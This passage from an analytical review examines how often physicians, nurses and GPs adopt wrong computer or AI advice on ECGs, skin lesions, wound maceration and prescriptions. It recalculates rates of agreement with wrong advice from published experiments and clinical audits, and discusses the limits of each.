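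In *Tell Me or Show Me*, Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025) asked 23 physicians in Würzburg to read nine ECGs. The physicians scored 56% without help and 80% with a printed diagnosis that was always correct. They had been told that the diagnosis came from a very good but imperfect algorithm. To explain the remaining errors, Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest that some physicians rejected the diagnosis because they could not find the evidence for it in the tracing. The same caution would also protect them from wrong diagnoses, but the experiment did not include any.

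Larger trials measure patient outcomes. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes a trial of 15,965 hospital patients in which some doctors received an AI reading of the ECG, with a warning if it indicated a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of their patients died, compared with 4.3% of patients whose doctors received no AI report. That benefit matters more to patients than how often doctors agree with the AI, but it is a net result, which would include any deaths or needless treatment caused by false alarms and false reassurance.

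The most informative recent data on how often clinicians change their answers come from Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection*. Their software checks ECGs for cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle that doctors normally confirm with a scan. Six cardiologists judged 403 ECGs without the software. A month later, they judged the same ECGs in a new order, this time with the software's diagnosis and its estimated probability of disease. Nearly two thirds of the patients had cardiomyopathy.

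Across 2,418 pairs of decisions, 317 changed from wrong to right and 100 from right to wrong, which raised accuracy by nine percentage points. The cardiologists had been right in 64.6% of their unaided decisions, or about 1,560, so they changed 6.4% of their right answers to wrong ones and corrected 37% of their wrong answers.

The 100 lost answers are an upper limit on how many correct answers wrong advice overturned, because in some cases the cardiologist may have rejected a correct verdict, as clinicians often did in the ear-image study by Yi and colleagues. But 6.4% is not an upper limit on how often wrong advice overturns a correct answer it contradicts, because it contradicted only a minority of the correct answers used to calculate that percentage. Suppose, for example, that the software was wrong on a quarter of the ECGs and the cardiologists had at first judged half of those correctly.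 Wrong advice would then have contradicted about 300 correct answers, and if it caused all 100 losses, it overturned a third of them. That would match the rate among the Milan breast radiologists, but a large share of the 100 could equally be due to ordinary inconsistency.

Doctors can be very inconsistent when they read difficult ECGs. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information*, had 19 doctors in Tianjin read 50 complicated ECGs twice, two weeks apart. The second time, an AI system displayed relevant facts from the patient's records, such as laboratory results and medication, but did not suggest a diagnosis. Average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 36.2%, but cardiologists still changed an average of 7.2 right answers to wrong ones, and trainees changed 4.0.

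Guo and colleagues express surprise that cardiologists were more likely than trainees to change a correct answer to a wrong one (P = .009). This is mostly because the cardiologists had more correct answers to lose. They started with about 23 each and the trainees with about 12, and both groups lost close to a third. The extra facts may have misled some of them, but no computer had proposed a wrong diagnosis. A before-and-after experiment on ECGs this hard could therefore record a loss of a third of correct answers even if wrong advice had no effect.

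## Wrong ECG readings accepted in routine care

In the first half of 2016, ECG machines at 31 primary health care centres in southern Sweden reported atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter in 988 patients. Atrial flutter is a related but more regular rhythm. Doctors treat both with anticoagulants, drugs that lower the risk of stroke by making blood clot less easily. Lindow and colleagues reviewed the tracings to find out how often the machines were wrong and whether the patients' doctors noticed.

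Two experienced readers re-examined the first such ECG from each patient. Where they disagreed with the machine, a heart rhythm specialist also read the tracing. They concluded that the machine was wrong in 89 patients (9%). It was wrong in 7% of its 908 reports of fibrillation and 34% of its 80 reports of flutter. About half of these 89 patients had come for a routine check-up of a condition such as high blood pressure or diabetes. Only 3% had come because of palpitations, so few had a complaint that clearly suggested a rhythm problem.

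Lindow and colleagues then looked for the doctor's own interpretation in each patient's records. They couldn't retrieve the records of four patients, and the records of another eight contained no interpretation. In the remaining 77 cases, the doctor had corrected the machine's error in 41 and accepted it in 36.

The wrong-advice agreement rate is therefore 36 out of 77, or 47%. This excludes 12 patients with missing information. Across all 89 errors, the true rate must lie between 40% (36 out of 89), if the doctors of all 12 corrected the machine, and 54% (48 out of 89), if they all accepted the error. The best estimate is 47% if the 12 cases were like the rest, but they may not have been, because a doctor who agrees with a printout has less reason to write anything about it.

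In nine cases the doctor asked a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time. If these nine are among the 41 corrections, doctors who decided alone accepted the error in 36 of 68 cases (53%). However, doctors who ask for a second opinion probably already doubt the printout, so these nine would not necessarily have accepted the error without one.

### The twelve patients on anticoagulants

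Lindow and colleagues counted twelve patients who started an anticoagulant because of the false diagnosis, leaving out anyone who had another reason to take the drug. Five of the twelve later received the right diagnosis, either at a follow-up visit or from the regional anticoagulation service, to which Swedish doctors refer everyone who starts these drugs. Lindow and colleagues mention no correction for the other seven, who may have gone on taking a drug they didn't need.

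None of the twelve had a major bleed on record, but so small a group provides little evidence about the danger. Lindow and colleagues cite a rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients per year. At that rate, twelve people taking the drug for a full year would have an average of at most about 0.5 major bleeds in total, so the most likely number is zero even if the drug was as risky for them as for anyone else. Patients with atrial fibrillation accept this risk in return for protection against stroke, a benefit these twelve did not get.

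Because of the false diagnosis, one patient also received a beta blocker and one received digoxin, both of which slow the heart. Doctors sent ten patients to an emergency department and referred one for cardioversion, a procedure that restores a normal rhythm, usually with an electric shock. They also requested nine heart tests, including five ultrasound scans.

Lindow and colleagues propose that physicians with strong ECG skills at the anticoagulation service reread the tracing of every patient referred there. This would probably have caught most of the twelve mistaken prescriptions. It would not help patients whose records contain the false diagnosis but who don't take anticoagulants, and a later doctor may act on that diagnosis.

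### Two hospital series

Hospital doctors corrected more of the computer's errors. *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) covered 2,298 ECGs that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation, from 1,085 patients. The label was wrong on 442 ECGs from 382 patients. For 92 of these patients (24%), the physician who had ordered the ECG did not correct the error.

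Bogun and colleagues report that, as a result, 39 of the 382 patients (10%) received inappropriate treatment, such as anticoagulants or drugs to control the heart's rhythm, and 90 (24%) had unnecessary tests. A wrong printout is unlikely to lead to treatment once a physician has corrected it. If all of these patients were among the 92 whose printouts were not corrected, 42% of the 92 received inappropriate treatment and 98% had unnecessary tests. In Sweden, a third of the patients whose doctors accepted the error received an anticoagulant.

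Forty-three patients, some of whom may also be among those treated or tested, received a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, the kind that comes and goes. This diagnosis is particularly hard to remove because a normal rhythm on a later ECG could just mean that the patient is between episodes.

Bae, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, also counted the cases the computer missed. Two cardiologists reread 10,279 ECGs, regardless of what the computer had reported. They found 98 on which it had reported atrial fibrillation that wasn't there and 119 on which it had missed atrial fibrillation that was. The Swedish researchers and Bogun's team started from ECGs that the computer had already labelled as atrial fibrillation, so they could not have found any missed cases. An uncorrected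 miss is an omission error and can leave a patient without protection against stroke.

Of the 217 errors, which included both false reports and missed cases, 17 (7.8%) went uncorrected. Lindow and colleagues give a correction rate of 85% for the same series, which leaves 15% uncorrected. Their figure may cover only the false reports, since 15 of the 98 would be 15%, and the other two uncorrected errors would then be missed cases. Even if all 17 were false reports, only 17% of false reports would have gone uncorrected. Some patients with uncorrected errors had inappropriate tests or treatment, but Bae and colleagues found no serious harm.

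| Series | Errors counted | Left uncorrected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindow and colleagues, primary care | 77 patients with a false report and a doctor's reading on file | 36 | 47% |
| Bogun and colleagues, hospital | 382 patients with a false report | 92 | 24% |
| Bae and colleagues, hospital | 98 ECGs with a false report | About 15, at most 17 | About 15% |
| Bae and colleagues, hospital | 217 ECGs with a false report or a missed case | 17 | 7.8% |

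Hospital doctors see more ECGs than primary care doctors and have cardiologists nearby, which probably explains part of the difference. The researchers also defined a correction differently. Bae and colleagues counted an error as corrected if a repeat ECG had the right computer reading, so in some cases the doctor may never have noticed the first mistake. Hospital patients are more likely to have a second ECG soon after the first.

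The quality of the software may also matter. The computer had wrongly reported atrial fibrillation at least once in 35% of Bogun's patients, compared with 9% in Sweden. The gap is somewhat exaggerated, because Bogun's patients had two such ECGs each on average and the Swedish researchers used only one per patient. Physicians who often see false reports may learn to check them, but a doctor in Swedish primary care who always believed the computer would have been right about these rhythms 91% of the time.

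### Changed and unchanged reports

Many hospitals store both the ECG machine's first report and the version that a physician signs. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two versions of 159,630 reports recorded at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2023. Physicians had changed 31.3% of them.

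This figure measures how often physicians edited the machine's text. It doesn't show how often the machine was wrong or how often physicians caught its mistakes, because Chiu and colleagues counted any difference in the text as a change. Rewording a correct sentence counted the same as deleting a false diagnosis of a heart attack. Some changes may also have made a report worse, and others may have removed one false finding but left another.

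The unchanged reports are just as ambiguous. Most were presumably correct. The rest contain errors that the physician accepted, but nobody reread the tracings to find them. A hospital where the machine made errors in 313 of every 1,000 reports and physicians fixed them all would have a modification rate of 31.3%. So would a hospital where physicians changed only the wording of 313 reports per 1,000 and missed serious errors in 100 others.

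Chiu and colleagues also tracked individual terms. Physicians most often deleted "inferior infarct" (heart attack damage in the lower wall of the heart), which they removed 1,925 times. They removed "anterior infarct", the equivalent at the front, 1,371 times. According to the abstract, these deletions affected 32.0% and 44.6%, respectively, of the automated reports that contained the terms. But these percentages are based only on the 49,889 reports that physicians changed in some way. They exclude reports that mentioned an infarct and went through unchanged, so physicians must have deleted each term from a smaller share of all the reports that contained it.

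The modification rate fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023, and Chiu and colleagues suggest that better software may be the reason. Their yearly figures show that it can't be the whole reason. Version 22 of the program produced most of the sampled reports from 2015 to 2020, yet the modification rate fell from 47.6% to 21.7% in that time. A newer version had come into use by 2019–20, but it produced only 14% of that period's reports. Even if physicians had left all of those unchanged, they would have changed only about 25% of the others. The physicians, their habits or their patients must have changed too. If physicians had come to trust the software more, that would also have lowered the rate, without improving the final reports.

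Less experienced physicians accepted more reports as printed. Those with under 15 years of experience changed 24.7%, compared with 41.5% of those with 16 to 23 years and 28.4% of those with more than 36. The pattern could reflect automation bias among younger doctors, but that would not explain why the most senior group changed almost as few. Individual editing habits are a likelier explanation. Half of the reports came from eight physicians, even after Chiu and colleagues limited each of them to 10,000, so one of the eight could shift a whole group's average. The researchers also excluded physicians who changed more than 95% of their reports, which suggests that editing habits vary widely.

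### Mistakes the doctors might have made alone

None of these series had a doctor read the same ECGs without seeing the printout, so we don't know how often doctors would have made the same error on their own. Such coincidental agreement was probably common in Sweden, where extra heartbeats made the rhythm irregular in about half of the 89 cases. An irregular rhythm can confuse a person as easily as a program, and Lindow and colleagues say several of the errors were hard to spot.

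In the experiment by Tsai and colleagues, residents gave the computer's wrong reading 34.6% of the time without seeing it. The Swedish records are compatible with coincidental agreement at that rate or at 10%. At 34.6%, the agreement beyond coincidence would be about 12 percentage points, and the printout would have changed the readings of only about a fifth of the doctors who would otherwise have read the rhythm differently. At 10%, the excess would be 37 points.

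Smith, a physician who writes a blog about ECGs, quotes a result from a 2019 study he led comparing two ECG programs. When the older program was wrong, the physician-reviewed reading was correct only 62% of the time (95% confidence interval 52% to 71%). Smith concludes that the computer had impaired the physicians' readings. He may well be right, but the 62% figure alone is not enough to establish this.

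A doctor can also have a sensible reason to accept a wrong printout. A patient with an earlier, well-documented episode of atrial fibrillation might have a normal rhythm with a few extra beats on the day of the ECG. If the machine reported atrial fibrillation, the report would be wrong about that tracing, but a doctor who knew the history would have grounds for believing it. Lindow and colleagues don't report how many of the 36 patients had such a history. They excluded treatment given for other reasons from their count of consequences, so the missing information weakens the 47% figure more than the count of twelve prescriptions.

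The number of machine errors is uncertain. The Swedish reviewers reread only tracings on which the computer had reported fibrillation or flutter, and they presumably knew this. If they sometimes accepted the computer's reading when in doubt, they missed some of its errors. The third expert would not have caught these because he saw only the tracings that the first two had already judged wrong. If an error was subtle enough for the reviewers to miss, the patient's doctor probably missed it too, so 47% could be too low.

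Researchers could estimate the missing comparison without running a trial. They could give the 89 misread tracings, mixed with ordinary ones and without the computer's reading, to other primary care doctors and count how many report atrial fibrillation. These doctors would not see the patients and would know they were being tested, but the result would still narrow the range of plausible values for coincidental agreement, which the records alone barely limit.

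## Wrong AI advice on skin lesions and wounds

Unlike the Swedish ECG records, most experiments with AI on skin lesions include the doctor's own diagnosis, made before any advice.

In these experiments, a doctor diagnoses one lesion from a picture, usually a dermoscopic one, taken through a lighted magnifier that shows colours and structures the naked eye misses. In some experiments the doctor decides only whether the lesion is benign or malignant, and in others the doctor chooses among seven diagnoses. Melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and a group that combines very early cancers with actinic keratoses (sun-damage growths) count as malignant. Ordinary moles, benign keratoses, dermatofibromas (small firm lumps) and blood-vessel growths are benign. An error rate over the seven diagnoses counts every mistake equally, although confusing two benign diagnoses seldom harms anyone and a patient whose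 doctor mistakes a melanoma for a mole may die of it.

### A faulty AI with seven diagnoses

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, recruited 302 people from 41 countries. Of these, 56% were board-certified dermatologists, 26% were dermatology residents and 13% were general practitioners. They worked online through batches of 28 images, four for each of seven diagnoses, and diagnosed each image first without help and then with it. When they saw a working AI's probability for each diagnosis, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

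The researchers then tested a faulty AI on 155 people. According to *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, suggestions from the journal's reviewers and editor helped them expand the original study to include this "rogue" AI. Where the AI had favoured the right diagnosis, they switched its probabilities so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis ranked highest. Each test contained two images with this altered output, seven with the AI's real output, and eight photos that patients had taken of their own skin.

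The median reader's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points with the real output and fell by 6.3 points with the faulty output. Both changes are measured from the reader's own first answers, so the faulty output lowered accuracy below the unaided level. The much larger falls in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues were not measured from unaided answers.

Tschandl and colleagues do not report unaided accuracy on the images with faulty advice, or how often readers finished with the AI's wrong diagnosis. If unaided accuracy was about 64%, as in the main experiment, the median reader lost roughly one right answer in ten. The average loss could be quite different. A reader who took a single test saw only two faulty suggestions, so their score could change only by 0, 50 or 100 percentage points.

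Readers must rarely have agreed with the wrong diagnosis by coincidence, because the researchers picked it at random from six wrong diagnoses. A reader who is wrong 36% of the time unaided would give that particular diagnosis about 6% of the time. For the real ECG errors in the experiment by Tsai and colleagues, the rate of coincidental agreement was 35%.

It is hard to say whether real AI errors would have misled these readers more or less. A random diagnosis, like the invented ones in Brno, should be easier to reject than a real error. But switching the probabilities also made the right diagnosis look unlikely, whereas a working AI that is wrong may still rank it second. That would give a doctor some reason to keep it, since readers in the main experiment who disagreed with the AI usually kept their own diagnosis only if the AI ranked it second or third.

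### Experience and confidence

Readers at all five levels of experience, from under one year of using a dermatoscope to more than ten years, were susceptible to the faulty AI. The paper does not give a percentage for each level, and the most experienced group had only 14 people.

With the working AI, the least experienced readers changed their first diagnosis in 26.0% of cases and the experts in 14.7%. Tschandl and colleagues counted an answer as confident if the reader gave it faster than that reader's average. Readers changed 14.7% of their confident answers and 37.5% of their hesitant ones.

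When the AI's leading diagnosis contradicted theirs, experts changed 29.8% of their confident answers (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 45.4%) and 53.9% of their hesitant ones (33.2% to 74.7%). The least experienced readers tended to change their answers even when they were confident.

Tschandl and colleagues suggest that experts who feel confident should ignore the AI or not consult it. With the AI, experts gained 13.4 points on hesitant answers and lost 0.7 points on confident ones, a loss that could easily be chance. Following this suggestion might also protect experts from wrong advice on the lesions they know best. That is an inference, because a quick answer may be careless rather than confident, and the researchers do not break down the faulty-AI results by confidence.

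Newer software helps in much the same way. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), 41 clinicians chose among seven diagnoses and were right 69% of the time unaided and 80% with the AI. The least competent gained 17 points and the most competent six. These averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. But the AI alone scored 81%, and clinicians who accepted its right answers and corrected many of its wrong ones would have clearly beaten that. They must therefore have rejected some good advice, adopted some bad advice, or both.

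### Dermatologists who seldom changed their minds

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave dermatologists some wrong AI advice. They published enough detail to calculate error rates without AI advice and after wrong advice. The 223 participants had an average of 15.5 years of experience, and most were recruited through one email to members of the German professional association.

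Each dermatologist rated 24 lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). A second slider then showed the AI's rating, and the dermatologist could change their own. The researchers had made up the AI's ratings, deliberately getting five of the 24 wrong, and told participants that the AI was 80% accurate.

| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Changed after advice | Share |
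|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 82 became wrong | 14.4% |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 became right | 10.0% |
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 6 became wrong | 0.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 became right | 0.5% |

On lesions where the AI gave wrong advice, the dermatologists' error rate rose from 49.0% to 56.1%. They switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in 82 cases, which is 14.4% of the right answers that the AI contradicted, 7.4% of all cases with wrong advice, and 1.5% of all cases in the experiment. Ordinary inconsistency explains almost none of these switches. When the AI agreed with a correct answer, dermatologists changed to a wrong one only six times in 2,853, presumably because they gave the second answer moments after the first.

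Dermatologists also usually ignored the AI when it was right and they were wrong, keeping their wrong answer in 1,245 of 1,384 such cases. Their overall accuracy rose only from 63.9% to 64.9%, although copying the AI every time would have given 79%. Right advice could have corrected 15 times as many errors as wrong advice caused.

Küper and colleagues report that the dermatologists relied very slightly more on right advice than on wrong advice, measured by how far the slider moved towards the AI's rating. But the table shows that they reversed a larger share of their right answers when wrong advice contradicted them (14.4%) than of their wrong answers when right advice did (10.0%).

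The scoring may explain the reversal. A rating counted as right only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or between 1 and 40 for a benign one, so any rating in between was wrong. A dermatologist who lowered their rating of a melanoma from 65 to 55 went from right to wrong without calling it benign. One who started at 30 had to raise their rating above 60 to be right.

The same rule misses some cases in which dermatologists adopted wrong advice. If a dermatologist was undecided about a melanoma, with the slider at 50, and lowered it to 20 because of the AI's wrong rating, both answers counted as wrong. The rate of agreement with wrong advice is therefore unknown, but it can't exceed 56.1%, the share of final answers that were wrong.

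The five lesions with wrong advice also happened to be harder than the other 19. Unaided, dermatologists were right 51.0% of the time on those five and 67.3% of the time on the rest. A gap that large would be very unlikely if the researchers had drawn a different five for each participant, so everyone probably received wrong advice on the same lesions. Another set of five might have given a noticeably different result.

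### Why reliance was so low

Participants here abandoned 14.4% of the correct answers that wrong AI advice contradicted. The figure was about 30% in the ear-image study by Yi and colleagues and at least a third among the Milan breast radiologists. The average was 20% across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed.

Küper and colleagues' dermatologists followed the AI less than members of the public did in an earlier experiment, which involved assigning paintings to art periods. The researchers attribute the difference to the dermatologists' expertise and lower trust, and to the higher stakes of medical decisions. However, no patient was involved, so the stakes were imaginary. Trust only weakly predicted who followed the AI. The researchers report that it explained 24% of the variation in accepting correct advice, but their test statistic implies about 6%.

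Being a specialist can't fully explain this, because other dermatologists have changed their answers much more often. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (2020), dermatologists looking for melanoma changed their answers in 46% of the cases where they had been wrong and a working classifier was right. That is more than four times the rate Küper and colleagues found. The experts Tschandl and colleagues tested also often deferred to the AI, even when they were confident.

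The slider is a more likely cause. On average, the dermatologists moved it only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's rating. Someone who rated a melanoma 30 and saw the AI's 80 would typically have ended at 35, still on the benign side. If the only choices had been "benign" and "malignant", some of these small shifts would have become changes of diagnosis, in both directions.

The advice was also less informative than a list of seven probabilities, which can remind a doctor of a diagnosis he or she had not considered. Readers in the 2020 experiment gained most (31.5 points) on the group that includes pigmented actinic keratoses, which people often misclassify. A single probability of malignancy does not suggest a specific diagnosis. Tschandl and colleagues found that such a number did not improve accuracy, although their readers had to choose one of seven diagnoses and so had less use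 for it.

Dermatologists may also doubt the technology. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2025), an Australian survey, 24.6% of respondents were willing to trust AI to diagnose skin cancer and 39.4% were not. Küper and colleagues told participants that their AI was 80% accurate, and a dermatologist who expects to do better has little reason to defer to it. The participants were right only 64% of the time by the researchers' scoring, but they didn't find out until the end.

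Clinicians with less training in the task seem to follow advice more. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), 50 general practitioners judged skin lesions with a fictitious AI. Correct advice raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%, but when the advice was wrong, only 10% disagreed with it. The abstract gives no unaided rate for the lesions with wrong advice, so some of the other 90% may have made the same mistake alone. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations in written cases, but the lack of an unaided answer also limits comparison between the two studies.

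The German dermatologists relied little on the AI, but this did not protect them much from wrong advice. They abandoned 14.4% of the correct answers that wrong advice contradicted, compared with about 10% for the readers who saw the faulty AI in 2020. The two groups differed in how much they gained from good advice.

### Wounds

Nurses and doctors who treat chronic wounds look for maceration, in which prolonged moisture makes the skin at the wound's edge soft and swollen. Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (2024), asked 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany whether photographs of wounds showed it. Participants judged six images without AI and then six with AI recommendations, half of which were wrong. The researchers did not tell them that the recommendations could be wrong.

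Participants agreed with the wrong recommendations about 39% of the time. The rate was 29% for those with certified training in wound care and 46% for those without. These figures count an answer of "not sure" as half an agreement.

The researchers used participants' unaided scores only in their statistical model and did not report them. Kücking, Hübner and Busch (2025) provide a substitute in *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, for which 481 health professionals judged 30 wound images without help. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, the professionals' error rate gives a rough estimate of how often clinicians would agree with incorrect AI advice by coincidence.

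| Participants | Agreement with wrong advice, 2024 | Unaided error, 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With wound-care qualification | 29% | 15% | 14 points |
| Without | 46% | 27% | 19 points |
| All | 39% | 21% | 18 points |

By this estimate, more than half of the agreement was coincidental, and wrong advice misled between a fifth and a quarter of the people who would otherwise have been right. The comparison is rough because the studies used different people and images. The later study included dermatology residents and specialists among those it counted as qualified, and it used images on which several experts had agreed unanimously. If the 2024 images were harder, coincidental agreement was higher than this estimate.

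A second calculation gives a similar answer. *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,338 decisions by 223 physicians and nurses, possibly including many of the same people. It reports an odds ratio of ten for a correct decision with right rather than wrong advice, which its abstract describes as "ten times more likely". If participants were right 61% of the time with wrong advice, as the 2024 figures suggest, multiplying the odds by ten makes them right about 94% of the time with right advice, which is only one and a half times as often. If half of the advice was again wrong, their average accuracy with advice would be about 78%. The study found no clear overall change from the unaided round, so unaided accuracy would also have been somewhere near 78%, close to the 79% found in the 2025 study.

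Busch, Kücking and Hübner, in *Potentials and Pitfalls of AI in Wound Care*, call professional qualification the strongest safeguard against wrong AI advice. In the table, qualified participants agreed with wrong advice 17 percentage points less often than the others, but they also made about 12 points fewer errors without any advice. Most of their advantage may therefore come from recognizing maceration, and only a small part from any greater resistance to the AI.

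The statistical model in the 2024 study adjusted for each person's unaided score, and training still mattered. However, a score on six images is a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably didn't fully account for differences in skill. The findings for some other characteristics were also inconsistent. Physicians agreed with wrong advice significantly less often than nurses in the 2024 analysis, but profession made no significant difference to accuracy in the 2026 analysis.

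### Explanations

Küper and colleagues suggest that explanations might help experienced doctors recognize when to follow the AI. An explanation could expose a wrong diagnosis if the doctor looks for the feature it names and doesn't find it, but it could also make the wrong diagnosis more convincing.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), Chanda and colleagues describe software they built that explains its diagnoses. It looks for the features that dermatologists use, calls a lesion a melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features, and then names and outlines them. In the test, 116 clinicians judged lesions first without the AI, then with its diagnosis, and then with both its diagnosis and its explanation. According to Küper and colleagues, the AI's diagnosis raised accuracy, but the explanation did not raise it further.

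*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) later found a small benefit from explanations. Its 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% when they saw only the AI's verdict and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Explanations improved the results of 34 dermatologists, worsened those of 20 and made no difference to 22. The comparison doesn't include scores without AI, and it combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. If explanations made both right and wrong verdicts more persuasive, the average could still rise because right verdicts were presumably more common. An experiment that planted wrong verdicts with matching explanations would show whether explanations make errors more persuasive. A language model could write a much more fluent case for a wrong diagnosis than this software can, but none of these skin and wound experiments used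 one.

### Alarms in a working clinic

Experimenters usually set their AI to be right about four times out of five, but accuracy can be far lower in practice. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (2026) covers the first 1,230 lesions that specialists saw after an AI assessment. The AI diagnosis shown to the dermatologist matched the pathologist's final diagnosis in only 28.6% of cases.

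This is partly because the service set the AI to miss as few cancers as possible. The AI may display "melanoma" even when it gives a lesion a 95% chance of being a harmless mole and a 5% chance of being a melanoma. Many of its wrong diagnoses are therefore likely to be false alarms.

Doctors seem more willing to accept false alarms from AI than false reassurance. Tschandl and colleagues found that readers who saw only a probability of malignancy switched between benign and malignant diagnoses at an average cutoff below 25%. In a survey described in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2026), 76% of dermatologists said an AI warning would make them more likely to biopsy a lesion they had thought benign, while 73% said a benign AI result would not make them less likely to biopsy a lesion they found suspicious.

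If dermatologists act as they said they would in the survey, wrong AI advice in a skin clinic will lead mainly to unnecessary biopsies, whereas the British mammogram readers erred more towards false reassurance. The survey recorded only intentions, though, and the German dermatologists rarely changed their answers when they saw simulated AI ratings.

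## Wrong prescribing advice to general practitioners and students

Prescribing advice can be wrong in more ways than advice about a skin lesion. A program may recommend a drug that doesn't treat the disease, a drug that is dangerous for the patient, or the correct drug at the wrong dose. Goddard included all three kinds of error in an experiment with 26 British general practitioners (GPs), which appeared in a 2012 thesis and a 2014 journal article.

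The GPs worked online through 20 short case histories. For each one, they typed a prescription in their own words and rated their confidence in it. The next page showed a suggestion from a simulated decision support program, and the GP could keep the first prescription or type a new one. The suggestion was wrong in six cases, chosen at random for each GP, with three from the ten hard cases and three from the ten of medium difficulty. An information page had warned the GPs that some answers might be incorrect.

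### A patient with depression and high blood pressure

In one case, a 33-year-old man has felt low for five weeks. He is tearful, eats poorly, wakes at night and asks for medication. Goddard accepted fluoxetine or any of three similar antidepressants as correct. The wrong suggestion was venlafaxine or duloxetine, which the marking scheme ruled out for people with high blood pressure. The case history mentions the man's blood pressure only once, between his irritability and his weight loss.

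GPs had to remember the detail about the patient's blood pressure, because the page with the suggestion did not repeat the history. Goddard left the history out because people who reread a case may change their answer even without advice. At work, a GP could check the blood pressure in the patient's open record within seconds, so the experiment probably made wrong advice harder to catch. One person who tested the website beforehand switched from fluoxetine to duloxetine on this case and described "a very real sense of falling for the automation bias".

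Some of the wrong suggestions were much more dangerous than others. For a four-month-old with ear infections, the program proposed four times the correct dose of amoxicillin. For a 25-year-old woman with glandular fever, it proposed children's doses of paracetamol and ibuprofen, calculated by body weight. If she weighed 60 kg, each dose of paracetamol would be 600 to 900 mg, within the correct adult range of 500 to 1,000 mg. However, the daily maximum would be 5.4 g instead of 4 g. Accepting either suggestion counted as one error.

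### One in twenty, one in six or one in three

| First prescription | Final prescription | Cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 235 | 45.2% |
| Right | Wrong | 27 | 5.2% |
| Wrong | Right | 68 | 13.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 190 | 36.5% |

The advice helped overall. GPs prescribed correctly in 262 of 520 cases before they saw it (50.4%) and in 303 afterwards (58.3%).

Goddard reports the 27 switches from right to wrong both as 5.2% of all cases and as 17.3% of the 156 cases with wrong advice. In many of those 156 cases, the GP's first prescription was already wrong, so the GP could not have made this error. Since the software assigned wrong advice at random, about 79 of the 156 cases should have begun with a right prescription. On that estimate, GPs who began with a right prescription and received wrong advice switched to a wrong one about 34% of the time.

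The 17% and 34% figures are best read as upper limits, because they count all 27 switches as following wrong advice, and Goddard does not report how many did. The true figures are probably not much lower, since people rarely abandon a right answer just after seeing computer advice that supports it, as the experiment with German dermatologists showed. Such mistakes are a little more likely in prescribing than in diagnosis, because a GP might switch from one suitable drug to another and get the new dose wrong.

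The 27 also leave out GPs who replaced one wrong prescription with the program's wrong prescription. GPs changed their prescription 117 times, and 22 of those changes were from right to right or from wrong to wrong. If all 22 were changes from a wrong prescription to the program's wrong prescription, GPs switched to wrong advice in 49 of 156 cases, or 31%. Some GPs may also have written the same wrong prescription as the program before seeing its advice. The wrong-advice agreement rate could therefore be well above 17%, but it can't be calculated from the published counts.

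The marking probably exaggerated how often the advice improved or worsened GPs' accuracy. Some GPs first named the right drug but no dose. If they then added the right dose from the advice, Goddard marked the first answer wrong and counted the change as an improvement. If they copied a wrong dose, Goddard marked the same first answer right and counted the change as an error caused by the advice. The thesis doesn't give the number of answers affected. Goddard explained that the direction of a change mattered more than whether an answer met an absolute standard.

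Typed prescriptions are difficult to judge. When three other clinicians marked a sample of 20 answers, overall agreement was 85%. Goddard usually marked a GP wrong for prescribing nothing, and the testers said they missed having a drug reference to consult. The unaided error rate of almost 50% is therefore not a fair estimate of how often GPs prescribe wrongly at work.

### Equally willing to follow good and bad advice

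GPs seem to have followed wrong advice almost as readily as right advice. By the same reasoning as before, they should have received right advice in about 181 cases where their first prescription was wrong. If every correction followed right advice, they corrected 68 of these, or 38%. After wrong advice, they gave up a similar share of their right prescriptions, 34%. With so few switches, the true rates could still differ by ten percentage points or more.

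If both rates stayed the same, such a program would improve prescribing overall as long as it was right about half the time. Because that standard is low, a program can raise average accuracy even though its users can hardly tell its good advice from its bad. The result also depends on how often users are wrong without the program, since GPs who made few mistakes would have less to gain and more to lose.

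GPs were less confident in their first answer when they later changed it (an average of 3.76 out of 6, compared with 4.5 when they did not). After switching, GPs whose change introduced an error were as confident as those whose change corrected one.

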